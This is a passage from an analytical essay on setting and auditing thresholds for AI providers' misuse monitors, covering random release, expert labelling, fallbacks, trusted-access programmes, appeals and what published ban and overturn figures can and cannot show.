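Manapat gives a hypothetical example of a million payments. The monitor scores 900,000 of them below the threshold, and 10,000 of these turn out to be fraudulent. Of the 100,000 above the threshold, the company releases 5,000 at random and finds that 4,000 are fraudulent and 1,000 honest.

| | Observed | Weight | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, below the threshold | 890,000 | 1 | 890,000 |
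| Fraud, below the threshold | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Honest, above the threshold | 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 |
| Fraud, above the threshold | 4,000 | 20 | 80,000 |

The estimated false-positive rate is 20,000 out of 910,000, or 2.2%. Precision is 80% and recall is 89%. With 5,000 released payments, the margin of error on the false-positive rate is only about 0.1 percentage points. Without the releases, the company could not estimate how many of the 100,000 blocked payments were legitimate.

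To learn this, the company knowingly lets through 4,000 frauds in addition to the 10,000 it missed. Stripe limits these losses by releasing more of the payments just above the threshold, where it is least certain, and very few of those with the highest scores, perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. The formula still works because each payment has its own weight. But one honest payment released with a chance of one in 10,000 counts as 10,000 honest payments, so Stripe's early estimates jumped whenever a payment like that entered or left the 90-day measurement period.

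The company can use the same releases to test a new threshold before adopting it. In another of Manapat's examples, the company has seen the outcomes of four payments. Two were frauds, scoring 45 and 65, with weights of 1 and 5. The other two were honest, one scoring 10 with a weight of 1 and the other scoring between 50 and 62 with a weight of 4. If the company blocks everything above 50, fraud makes up five of the nine units of weight it blocks, a precision of 56%. If it raises the threshold to 62, precision rises to 100% and recall stays at five-sixths. Four payments are too few to support a conclusion, but with millions the company could tell whether a higher threshold would block fewer honest customers without missing much more fraud.

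Manapat warns that the calculation assumes independent cases. A thief may try the same card ten times in a row, and if each attempt had a separate 5% chance of release, the thief would have a 40% chance of getting at least one through. The company should therefore make one random decision for the whole payment session.

### What to do when a release could be catastrophic

An AI provider can't use random release for requests about biological weapons, because nobody can take back instructions for growing a dangerous virus the way a card company can refund a fraudulent charge. A lower release rate would make a disaster less likely but wouldn't rule it out.

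An AI provider would also learn less from random release than Stripe does. The method works for Stripe because cardholders eventually report the frauds, but an AI provider would seldom hear of an attack that a released answer had made possible. It could read the rest of the conversation for clues, but it would often still be guessing. Random release is still worth trying for milder requests inside a safety margin, as in the experiment on lost customers described earlier.

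A provider has several safer ways to estimate its errors. One is to run a new monitor or threshold in shadow mode, as Anthropic did with Constitutional Classifiers++. This shows how many real users' requests the new setting would flag, including requests from users that no public dataset represents. It doesn't show which flags would be correct, and the existing monitor still affects the traffic, since users it blocked may have left or reworded their requests.

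Experts can label a random sample of flags to find out which are correct. AI providers have an advantage over card companies because they can still read a blocked request. In the example with 1,090 flags, reading 200 at random would give a precision of 8%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. That would be enough to show that nearly all the flags were wrong. Experts will still struggle to label dual-use questions. Appeals provide more labels, but only for users who complain.

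Finding misses is much harder. The monitor in this example passes about 999,000 requests, of which ten are abusive, so 2,000 chosen at random would probably contain none. Sampling just below the threshold is more efficient. If five of the ten misses were among the 10,000 highest-scoring requests that passed, a random 2,000 of those would contain one miss on average, which would count as five under Stripe's weighting. But if the experts wrongly judged 1% of harmless requests to be abuse, they would also report 20 misses that weren't real, so a second expert should check each apparent miss before anyone changes the threshold. This search would still not find attacks that the monitor scores as entirely harmless.

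A provider can use synthetic tests, which run invented or previously recorded attacks through the monitor. The tester already knows that each one is an attack, so the labels are reliable, and nobody gets a harmful answer. But Pramod and colleagues point out that no list of harmful aims is complete, so benchmarks probably make monitors look safer than they are.

A test set can also give a misleading error rate when its cases are unusually hard. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a test of the model's own answers built from difficult conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that its error rates don't represent average traffic. Such a test is useful for comparing one version with the next, but a provider can't use it to estimate the error rate among real users.

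Of these substitutes, expert labels are the best for measuring false positives, and synthetic tests are the best for noticing that recall on known attacks has fallen. Neither provides a trustworthy estimate of how much abuse of new kinds a monitor misses, and I doubt any provider has one.

### Codex users flagged in February 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on February 5, 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety rules, which meant additional safeguards. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable but couldn't rule it out.

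OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* warned that the monitors might affect developers and security professionals "while we calibrate our policies and classifiers". The company was admitting that it hadn't settled the threshold and that it expected to interrupt some honest users in the process.

The safeguards sent some users' requests to a less capable model. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a subscriber describes the model becoming slower and feeling different on the afternoon of February 12. The subscriber turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 had answered. The problem returned even after the subscriber had verified their identity with OpenAI. One log isn't enough to prove that a misuse monitor was responsible, but other users were complaining too. Some of the wrong flags seem to have come from a bug that OpenAI then fixed, rather than from a badly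 chosen threshold.

According to what appears to be a company statement in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, users could verify their identity to regain access to the model. OpenAI also planned to add notices to its Codex apps telling people when the checks had rerouted them. Neither discussion gives the share of users affected.

The missing notices made the errors more annoying and harder to find. People who don't know a monitor has flagged them can't report the mistake, so the provider loses one of its few sources of labels about honest users. Most people whose answers got slightly worse would probably have blamed the model.

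Monitoring the flag rate should catch a sudden failure of this kind quickly. A provider that handles 10,000 sessions an hour and normally reroutes 1% of them should see about 100 reroutes an hour, give or take 20. If the rate jumped to 5%, it would see about 500, and an engineer could notice within an hour, well before a user had to search through logs. Setting the right rate for a new model is harder, because the model, its safeguards and many of its users arrive together. Releasing the model to a small share of accounts first would give the provider some real traffic to calibrate on.

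### A working routine

Providers need several measurements, because each one misses some kinds of drift.

| What to track | How often | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic flagged, by model, product and type of customer | Hourly | Bugs and sudden changes in use |
| Expert labels for a random sample of flags | Weekly | Whether extra flags are abuse or honest work |
| Expert labels for requests just below the threshold | Weekly | Some of the misses |
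| Results on fixed sets of known attacks and honest specialist requests | Before each update | Whether the update made the monitor worse |

Breaking down the flag rate by customer type matters because a large rise among biologists can barely change the overall average. Comparisons should also account for weekends and holidays, when different people use the service.

A provider can also look for drift in the requests themselves, without waiting for labels. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) notes that researchers mostly detect drift after a monitor's error rate has risen. It instead measures changes in the payments directly, using Belgian card data from March to May 2015. An AI provider could train a simple classifier to distinguish last month's requests from this week's. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the traffic probably hasn't changed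 much. If it succeeds, someone should find out why, though the cause may be harmless, such as the start of the school year.

The provider should check the threshold again whenever it releases a new model, changes the monitor or enters a new market. Between these events, a change in the number of flags is a reason to investigate but not to move the threshold. Suppose flags suddenly rise. In the earlier table, 400 randomly chosen flags would contain about 17 cases of abuse if new honest users had caused the rise, and about 61 if abuse had doubled. The provider may want to loosen the threshold or retrain the monitor on the new users' requests in the first case, but should keep or tighten the threshold in the second. Software that automatically held the number of flags constant would loosen the threshold in both cases.

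The provider can choose a new threshold using recent labelled traffic, then check it on traffic from a later week that wasn't used to choose it. It can then run the new threshold in shadow and apply it to a few per cent of accounts before extending it to everyone. Tax and colleagues note that online companies often test website changes on some users first. The remaining users provide a comparison, which helps separate the effect of the change from anything else that happened that week.

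This process is sometimes too slow for new attacks. In such cases, fraud teams write a simple rule that blocks the new pattern until the monitor can detect it. Misuse teams could do the same, as long as each rule has an expiry date. Otherwise, a rushed rule might keep blocking honest users long after attackers have stopped using the pattern.

A provider also needs to be able to undo a change quickly. It should store each threshold with the monitor and model it belongs to, because a score of 0.7 may mean something different in the next version. It should also decide in advance what will trigger a rollback, such as a flag rate three times the expected one for an hour, and who has the authority to order one overnight.

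The old threshold is safe to restore only if it suits the current model. If the provider chose it for a weaker model, it may let through requests that have since become dangerous. In that case, it is safer to send requests on the affected topics to the older model while engineers repair the new monitor.

Even after a provider rolls back a threshold that was too strict, wrong flags may remain on the risk records of honest accounts. The provider should find every account flagged during the faulty period, rescore its requests with the restored monitor and remove the flags that no longer apply. If the threshold was too loose, the provider should rescore the requests that got through and look for abusive accounts, although it can't take back the answers they received. For the most dangerous subjects, it therefore makes sense to tighten a threshold as soon as there is good reason and to loosen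 it only in small steps.

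## Responses between allowing and blocking

A provider can respond to a doubtful request by asking the user for proof, passing the request to a weaker model, slowing the account down or having a person review it, instead of answering in full or refusing. It then needs two thresholds. It allows requests that score below the lower one, blocks those above the upper one, and uses one of these intermediate responses for the rest.

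### From one threshold to two

Suppose a check costs c and always reveals whether a request is abuse. If the request has probability p of being abuse, the provider can compare three expected costs.

| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Allow | p × C_FN |
| Check | c |
| Block | (1 − p) × C_FP |

As in the single-threshold rule, C_FN is the cost of a miss and C_FP the cost of a false positive. Checking is cheaper than allowing when p is above c / C_FN, and cheaper than blocking when p is below 1 − c / C_FP. The provider should therefore check when

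c / C_FN < p < 1 − c / C_FP

If a check costs $1, a miss $5,000 and a false positive $5, checking is the cheapest response to requests with a 0.02% to 80% chance of being abuse. For a request with a 5% chance, allowing it costs $250 on average, blocking it costs $4.75 and checking it costs $1. A single threshold between allowing and blocking would block everything above 0.1%, so the provider would now also check requests between 0.02% and 0.1% that it used to allow.

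Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, apply the same three actions to a different problem. Some AI systems look up documents before they answer, and an attacker can plant false ones, so a filter passes, blocks or escalates each document. Their total loss counts the planted documents that the filter passes and the honest ones it blocks, plus a fixed penalty for each escalation. Without that penalty, escalating everything would give the lowest loss. They trace the three-way rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, but their main experiments don't test the rule.

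The experiments show that a middle option is useless when a monitor's scores cluster near 0 or 1. In 12 of 26 test conditions, using a threshold based on costs changed no decision, because telltale signs in the planted documents had pushed the scores towards those extremes. A provider whose monitor is similarly overconfident will find few requests between its two thresholds, however carefully it sets them.

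### When the check makes mistakes

A fixed price for each escalation covers the cost of checking but not the cost of a wrong answer. Let m be the share of abusers who pass the check and f the share of honest users who fail it. If the provider allows everyone who passes and blocks everyone who fails, a check has an expected cost of

c + p × m × C_FN + (1 − p) × f × C_FP

Comparing this with the costs of allowing and blocking gives a new range:

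(c + f × C_FP) / ((1 − m) × C_FN + f × C_FP) < p < ((1 − f) × C_FP − c) / ((1 − f) × C_FP + m × C_FN)

The table uses the same prices as before.

| Abusers who pass | Honest users who fail | Check when p is between |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.02% and 80% |
| 1% | 5% | 0.025% and 6.8% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.028% and 0.74% |
| 50% | 5% | 0.05% and 0.15% |
| 75% | 5% | never |

As more abusers pass the check, the lower threshold barely moves at first, but the upper one falls sharply. If one abuser in ten passes, a request that started with a 5% chance of being abuse still has about a 0.55% chance after the user passes. That is above the 0.1% at which the provider would block, so it would have to block the request whatever the result. The most suspicious requests therefore need either a very reliable check or a block.

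### Asking the user for proof

Card issuers use step-up authentication, an extra identity check for purchases that look risky. Under the 3-D Secure 2.0 protocol, the issuer can send a one-time code to the cardholder's phone, and the purchase goes through if the shopper enters it. The issuer can also decline the purchase or block the card.

In *Investigation of 3-D Secure's Model for Fraud Detection*, Ali, Groß and van Moorsel (2020) tested how issuers choose between these actions. They made 64 purchases with four cards belonging to one of the experimenters, varying the price ($13 or $406), the country (the UK, where the cards came from, or Germany) and the browser data sent to the issuer. Changing any one of these raised the odds of a challenge five- to sevenfold. But even when they changed both the country and another factor, the chance of a challenge reached only 60%.

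Declines followed a different pattern. At home, issuers declined fewer than 5% of ordinary purchases and about 40% of those with one factor changed. Abroad, they declined about 60% of purchases, and nearly all of those with another factor changed. Only the country clearly affected whether they blocked the card. The estimates are rough because there were only 64 purchases, but they suggest that issuers weighed the evidence differently for each action, rather than using a single scale of suspicion. The cardholder made every purchase, so every decline was false, and asking for a code might have let some of the purchases go through.

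A challenge can still lose honest customers. *Doing good by fighting fraud* (Din, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) studied a check that asks people to scan their payment card with a phone camera to prove that they have it. Across 496 apps, users gave up on 537,359 of about 3.5 million scans, or 15%, after trying for an average of 16 seconds on Android phones and 21 seconds on iPhones.

The scan succeeded on 89% of iPhones but on only 32% of the slowest Android phones, where the software ran too slowly to read the card. Those phones made up 45% of the Android phones in the study. Not all the failures are false positives, since thieves without a card would also have given up, but thieves can't explain why success depended so heavily on the speed of the phone. If f is 68% and one abuser in ten passes, the range in which the check is worth using shrinks to between about 0.10% and 0.12%. A check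 that works well for most customers can therefore be close to useless for those with cheap phones. Din and colleagues built a faster version that cut the number of devices with this problem by a factor of ten.

Step-up authentication has a more basic weakness for an AI provider, because the account's owner may be the attacker. A card issuer mainly wants to know whether the cardholder is making the purchase, and a code sent to a phone settles most of that. The same code would show an AI provider only that the account's owner is typing. It would catch hijacked accounts and little else, so m would be high. Proof about the user's work is more useful, but some users can't provide it easily. Someone who wants to test a website for weaknesses can show that they control it by publishing a code there, while a virologist has no equally quick way to prove what an answer is for.

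### Fallbacks and rate limits

A provider can fall back to a weaker model without learning anything about the user. An honest user loses the difference between the two models' answers, and an abuser gets only the weaker model's help. Suppose the fallback costs an honest user $1, compared with $5 for a block, and gives an abuser a tenth of the dangerous help. The provider should use the fallback when the chance of abuse is between about 0.02% and 0.8%, and block above that. If the weaker model gives half the dangerous help, the range narrows to between 0.04% and 0.16%. If it gives none, the provider never needs to block.

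Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists the cyber work that still goes to its Opus models: penetration testing, writing exploits, and searching compiled programs for flaws. Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session than with Fable 5's earlier safeguards, partly because Anthropic had started allowing searches for vulnerabilities. A better fallback model reduces the loss to honest users but may also give abusers more help, so the provider has to recalculate the upper threshold whenever it replaces that model.

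A fallback also preserves a user's work only if the weaker model can take over. In most of Anthropic's benchmark tests of Fable 5.1, an Opus model finished the tasks on which the safeguards intervened. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, those tasks scored zero. When the weaker model can't take over, the user loses as much as if the provider had blocked the request.

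Rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can send, suit harms that grow with volume. In the earlier example of an attacker who keeps rewording a request, a cap of three attempts instead of ten cuts the chance of success from 59% to 24%. A limit on phishing emails reduces the number of victims, but a limit does little against someone who needs a single dangerous answer. Attackers can also spread requests over many accounts. Anthropic says that companies copying its models' abilities often use thousands of fake accounts.

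Most honest users never reach a generous usage limit, so the provider can impose one even when it has very little suspicion of an account. The first honest users to reach it would be developers running large batches of agents, so the provider should base each account's limit on its normal use.

### Human review and account bans

Human review costs too much to use on a single blocked request. If a review and a false positive each cost $5, even a perfect reviewer saves nothing compared with blocking. Review makes sense before actions that do more damage when wrong.

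A wrong ban takes the whole service away from an honest user. Suppose each wrong ban costs $500 and an abuser who stays will do $5,000 of further harm. Without review, the provider should ban an account when the chance that it is abusive exceeds about 9%. If a $5 human review always gave the right answer, the provider should review every account whose chance of being abusive is between 0.1% and 99%.

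If reviewers are right 83% of the time, like the security staff Moosmann and colleagues tested, the range shrinks to between about 2% and 32%. Above 32%, one reviewer's opinion that an account is innocent isn't strong enough evidence to prevent a ban. Few people would accept banning an account on a 40% suspicion, which suggests either that a wrong ban costs far more than $500 or that such cases need a second, independent reviewer.

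The threshold for a ban also depends on how much harm the provider's milder measures would prevent. If the monitor would block 90% of the abuser's later harm anyway, a ban prevents only $500 more, and the threshold rises from 9% to 50%. After a ban, the provider also can no longer watch what the person does, and the person may open another account.

The value of human review also depends on who does it. Under Anthropic's planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, business customers will keep their data on their own cloud systems and, by default, do any human review themselves. A customer's security team may recognise immediately that a colleague is running an authorised test, but its review offers no protection if the organisation itself is the abuser.

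### Referral to the police

A provider blocks or bans people for misusing the model, but it should base any referral to the police on whether they are likely to hurt someone. If it is almost certain that an account has broken its rules on violent content but thinks the owner has only a one-in-10,000 chance of attacking anyone, it can reasonably ban the account without reporting it.

The benefit of a referral also depends on what the police can do with it. Suppose an attack would cause $10 million of harm and a wrong referral costs $20,000, counting police time and the harm that a visit from armed officers does to an innocent person. If the report names a person and a place, and gives the police a one-in-ten chance of preventing the attack, the threshold for referral is about 2%. If it contains only a vague threat from an untraceable account, and the chance is one in 1,000, the threshold is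 67%. The dollar figures are guesses, but the example shows why specific and imminent threats should have a much lower threshold than disturbing conversations.

A low threshold leads to wrong referrals, and the weak reports also take investigators' time from the strong ones, as in Takáts's model of money-laundering reports. A person should read the whole conversation before the provider sends a report, because fiction, research and intrusive thoughts can look like plans when a monitor scores only a few lines.

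### Trusted access as a lower base rate

All of these responses apply once a request looks suspicious. With trusted access, the provider instead verifies users in advance. If verification works, abuse is rarer among verified users, so the same suspicious content is less likely to be abuse when a verified user sends it.

Suppose one request in 10,000 from ordinary users is abusive, and one in 100,000 from verified users. If missing an abusive request does 1,000 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate one, the provider should block an ordinary user's request when its content is about ten times as common in abuse as in honest work. For a verified user, the content has to be about 100 times as common. The provider blocks at the same 0.1% chance of abuse in both cases, but it needs stronger evidence to reach that chance for verified users because their requests are less likely to be abusive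 to begin with.

Kumar and Sahaym write this as a multiplier, κ, on the odds that a document is bad. If ρ is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false positive, the threshold for a score that ignores the source is

1 / (1 + ρ × κ)

With ρ at 1,000, an ordinary user has a κ of 1 and a threshold of 0.1%. A verified user with a κ of 0.1 has a threshold of about 1%. Kumar and Sahaym don't let κ fall below 0.25, so no source can get more than a fourfold reduction in suspicion. At that limit, the threshold would be 0.4%.

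Under this formula, trusted access doesn't always justify a looser threshold. If verified users are a tenth as likely to commit abuse but can do ten times as much damage because the provider has given them more dangerous abilities, the two effects cancel out and the threshold stays at 0.1%.

### What the programmes ask for and unlock

Users rerouted from GPT-5.3-Codex could regain access to it by verifying their identity through OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. Trusted Access also had an invite-only programme for security teams that needed more capable or more permissive models. OpenAI still aimed to stop trusted users from stealing data, making malware or running destructive or unauthorised tests.

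Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) now has three tiers, which differ in both the work they unlock and the proof they require.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Work unlocked | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attack tests on systems such as power grids |
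| Main requirements | Identity check, description of the work, multi-factor login | Also background checks, controlled devices, and evidence such as certifications | Also managed devices and an in-depth review involving the US government |
| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target wait | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None set |

The higher tiers unlock more dangerous work and demand more proof, as the formula implies they should. Every tier still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. Security firms also need separate approval, which takes about a week, before they use the access for clients. Anthropic warns that approved users may still run into blocks on permitted work.

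Biologists have gained access more slowly. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it planned to give selected researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. By September, it had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, in partnership with the US government. They use Mythos 5.1 with biology safeguards designed for professional research and its other safeguards unchanged. Most biologists could not apply until November, about five months after the launch, when Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invited applications from life scientists.

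OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers". Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* accepts only select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things.

Data retention terms have been a separate obstacle. Anthropic keeps Mythos traffic for 30 days by default to look for misuse. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an application form from April, excluded organisations with zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store their requests. By December, organisations with an exemption for Fable or Mythos could keep that exemption while using the cyber programme internally. Without one, a hospital or a defence contractor may be unable to join.

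### Identity checks and delay as burdens

In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product they worked on. The model found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer refused to hand over an identity document and wait days for permission to repair their own product, and instead used an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, to confirm and fix the flaw.

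The engineer's complaint was partly out of date, because the claim that applicants forfeit any exemption from data retention was more accurate in April than in November. Anthropic also says that nobody needs to join the programme to patch known issues, so the block may have been a mistake. That would strengthen the engineer's case, because users shouldn't have to get verified to avoid a monitor's errors on routine work.

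Whether verification is worthwhile depends on how often the monitor wrongly flags someone. If applying for trusted access takes an hour of a $60-an-hour engineer's time and each false positive costs $5, the application pays off after 12 avoided false positives. A penetration tester might reach that in a week, but someone who gets two false positives a year would need six years. Occasional users therefore have little reason to apply and remain under the strict threshold, where only a more accurate monitor will help them.

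Requiring identity documents exposes users to leaks, and a leaked passport scan can do more lasting harm than a blocked request. Anthropic says that the verification company Persona holds the documents and selfies, and that contracts restrict their use to verification and fraud prevention. These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it. Requiring identification seems reasonable for writing exploits, because a person who has shown who they are has more to lose by committing a crime, but it is out of proportion for ordinary debugging.

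### People who can't qualify

Students, independent researchers and small firms may do honest work that they can't easily document. Anthropic doesn't accept student cards as identification, but a student with a passport and a paid plan can apply for Defense Access. Individuals can't apply for Red Team Access. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work.

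These requirements plausibly lower the chance of abuse, because an established firm has written permission from its clients, colleagues who may notice misuse, and a reputation to lose. But lacking a certificate isn't evidence of bad intent, so a person who fails to qualify should face the ordinary threshold, not a stricter one.

A trusted-access programme can by itself make the threshold stricter for users outside it. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 requests to write exploits, ten of them abusive. If verified professionals send 9,000 of the honest requests and move to trusted access, 1,000 requests remain, including the same ten abusive ones, so the base rate of abuse rises from 0.1% to 1%. Under the expected-cost rule, the provider would treat the remaining students and independents with ten times the suspicion, although none of them has changed their behaviour.

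This is a good reason to make the lowest tier easy to enter, as Anthropic has tried to do with Defense Access. A university could also vouch for its students and supervise their use, which would give the provider much of the assurance it gets from a company.

### Stolen, sold and misused credentials

Attackers have more to gain from a verified account than from an ordinary one. In the earlier example, verified users were a tenth as likely as others to send an abusive request. If attackers took over two of every 10,000 verified accounts, and half of the requests from those accounts were abusive, that difference would disappear.

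Anthropic's security requirements aim to prevent other people from using a verified user's access. Defense Access requires organisations to replace their API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon expires. From December 15, it will also require phishing-resistant logins and ban long-lived keys. These rules do less to stop an account holder from selling access, so the provider still has to monitor verified users.

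Real scientists can misuse a model too. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that in September Anthropic blocked scientists whose use could have supported biological weapons development. Experts are more likely to have an honest explanation for their use, but they are also more capable of causing harm if they are dishonest. A biology programme should look at the project and the institution's oversight as well as the applicant's degree.

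A provider could adjust trust as it learns how an account behaves, but in Kumar and Sahaym's simulations, trust could be slow to fall. In one setting, reviewers had to confirm 19 documents in a row as poisoned before a source that had built up trust fell back to neutral. In another, where poisoned documents were rarer to begin with, it took three. For biological weapons, even three would be far too many, so one confirmed attempt should end access immediately.

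The other difficulty is that quick punishment also hurts honest users. The simulated system counted bad reports for about four times as long as good ones, to catch sources that mix good and bad documents. In the setting with rarer poisoning, an honest source would lose its favourable standing if reviewers wrongly condemned more than 1.3% of its documents. A virologist whose questions often look alarming could easily have a larger share than that wrongly flagged, so a provider should reduce trust only after a careful review, not after each flag.

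### Unequal treatment of groups

Under trusted access, what people can do with a model depends on who they are as well as what they ask. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, only certain US organisations could use it. In October, Anthropic said it considers an applicant's legal environment, the risk that someone will divert the model's abilities, and the risk that a government will compel access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

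Some of these concerns are legitimate, since even an honest company can pose a risk if a government can force it to hand over its access. But judging that risk by country is crude, and an honest defender there can't change the judgment. The wrong refusals also fall repeatedly on the same people, whose hospitals and power grids need protection as much as anyone's.

A provider can reasonably use a group's base rate when it has good evidence of a large difference. A guess that abuse is twice as common in one country doesn't meet that standard. Acting on that guess would lower the threshold from 0.1% to 0.05%, which would prevent little harm compared with the resentment and exclusion it would cause. Evidence about the applicant, such as a record of reporting flaws responsibly, should be able to outweigh where they live.

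The checks can also discriminate by accident. Anthropic's identity check requires a physical government document and a phone with a camera, and may include a live selfie. The slow Android phones in Din and colleagues' study show how a technical requirement can exclude poorer users. A provider could detect this by comparing failure rates across phones, countries and types of applicant, and could offer another way to prove identity where honest people often fail.

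## Notice and appeal for people wrongly flagged

People who are wrongly flagged by a monitor need a way to appeal. A successful appeal restores their access and gives the provider a corrected label. Such labels are hard to get because the provider never sees what a user would have done with the answer to a blocked request.

A reviewer's decision isn't always a good training label, though. Under the weights given earlier for bans, the provider should ban any account with more than about a 9% chance of being abusive. If a reviewer puts that chance at 30% after reading an appeal, the ban stands, although the person is probably innocent. If the provider then recorded the case as confirmed abuse, it would train its next monitor to repeat the error. Reviewers should therefore record how likely they think abuse is, as well as their decision.

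### What an appeal needs

People can't appeal until they know the provider has acted against them. In February, OpenAI rerouted some Codex users without telling them, and they had no reason to complain until they noticed that the answers had changed.

Wrongly flagged users also need to know why they were flagged. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) describes a Toronto woman, Jasmine Ault, whose Facebook and Instagram accounts Meta closed in September. Meta told her only that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules". She learned within minutes of appealing that her case was closed and that she couldn't appeal again. She never reached a human, only chatbots that couldn't help. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that many wrongly banned users can appeal only to more AI.

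Telling users why they were flagged also helps those who did break a rule. Meta lets people clear a first minor violation by completing a short course on the rule they broke. Nearly half of those who responded to a question about it said they hadn't known the rule.

The reviewer needs the authority to reverse the decision and some evidence that the monitor didn't have. On June 5, 2026, a fault led OpenAI to suspend some accounts by mistake. Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), a copy of the company's status log, shows that OpenAI identified the problem at 2:20 p.m. and had restored access by about 7 p.m. But that month, in the forum thread *Account Deactivated*, rvarella complained that OpenAI was denying appeals without explanation. In another thread, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a support worker suggested that a user's appeal might have failed because OpenAI had processed it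 before fixing a mistaken mass suspension. A reviewer who relies on the same faulty record as the monitor will probably uphold the mistake. After a fault like this, a provider should reopen every appeal it rejected while the fault lasted.

Finally, an appeal needs a deadline that suits the action taken. Someone whose request is blocked in the middle of a task needs an answer within minutes, while a banned user might manage for a few days. Anthropic promises to reply "as soon as we can". OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) sets no deadline either, and says only that the company "may" tell users what it did and why. Anthropic does let people banned for breaking its usage policy log in to export their data, which reduces the harm of a wrong ban while they wait.

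Wrongly flagged users' chances of getting their accounts back shouldn't depend on how much attention their complaints get. The developer whose Google account made the news in November got it back within a day, but Sharma notes that the complaint had spread widely and reached a Google DeepMind employee. Other users usually have to rely on the appeal form. Google says it will let more users restore suspended accounts themselves by text message, which should help when the question is whether someone has hijacked the account.

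### Why overturn rates are not error rates

Companies often publish their overturn rate, which is the share of appeals that succeed. This rate covers only decisions that were appealed, so it doesn't measure the share of all decisions that were wrong.

Suppose a provider bans 100,000 accounts, 5% of the owners appeal, and reviewers overturn 10% of the appealed bans. If the reviewers are always right, 500 of the 5,000 appealed bans were wrong. Nobody has checked the other 95,000, so the published figures are consistent with anywhere from 500 to 95,500 wrongful bans, an error rate between 0.5% and 95.5%.

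In general, if B is the number of bans, a the share appealed and o the share of appeals overturned, then

B × a × o ≤ wrongful bans ≤ B × a × o + B × (1 − a)

The range is wide because almost nobody appeals. Two monitors of very different quality could produce identical appeal figures.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| People wrongly banned | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Share of them who appeal | 25% | 2.5% |
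| Abusers banned | 98,000 | 80,000 |
| Share of them who appeal | 4.6% | 5.6% |
| Appeals | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Appeals overturned | 500 | 500 |

If we also assume that wrongly banned people are at least as likely to appeal as abusers, the share of bans that are wrong can't exceed the overturn rate. In this example, that narrows the range a great deal, to at most 10,000 wrongful bans. The assumption holds for Monitor A but not for Monitor B.

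It may well hold when most bans fall on automated fake accounts, whose owners can open new ones instead of appealing. But many honest people don't appeal either. Some never find out what happened, and others can switch to a rival more quickly than they can fill in a form. A researcher with a dangerous-sounding project may be reluctant to draw more attention to it, and someone who writes poorly in the provider's language may expect to lose.

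An abuser with a valuable account has good reason to appeal, because appealing takes little effort and the reviewer might grant the appeal by mistake. OpenAI warns that it may act against people who misuse its complaints process.

A provider can settle most of the uncertainty by having experts check a random sample of the bans that nobody appealed. If they read 1,000 of the 95,000 unappealed bans and found 20 wrongful ones, the provider could estimate about 1,900 wrongful bans among them and 2,400 in total, with a likely range of roughly 1,700 to 3,400. This takes much less work than reviewing 5,000 appeals.

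The calculation also assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. If they overturned only 80% of wrongful bans and never restored an abuser, 500 reversals would imply 625 wrongful bans among the appeals. If they sometimes restored abusers, the true number could be below 500.

A successful appeal can also help people who didn't appeal. If a reviewer finds that a classifier mistook a harmless file format for a weapons query, the provider can search for other accounts it banned for the same reason and restore them too.

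### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million bans, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for January to June 2026. The company has published such figures for each half-year since late 2024.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Share of bans appealed | Share of appeals overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
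| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 5.1% | about 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months and reversed about 25 times as many bans. A larger share of the bans may have been mistakes, or reviewers may have become more willing to reverse bans. The kinds of accounts Anthropic banned may also have changed.

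If Anthropic's reviewers were always right and had decided every appeal, the number of wrongful bans would be between 42,000 and about 11 million. If people wrongly banned were also at least as likely to appeal as those rightly banned, the maximum would fall to about 1.2 million.

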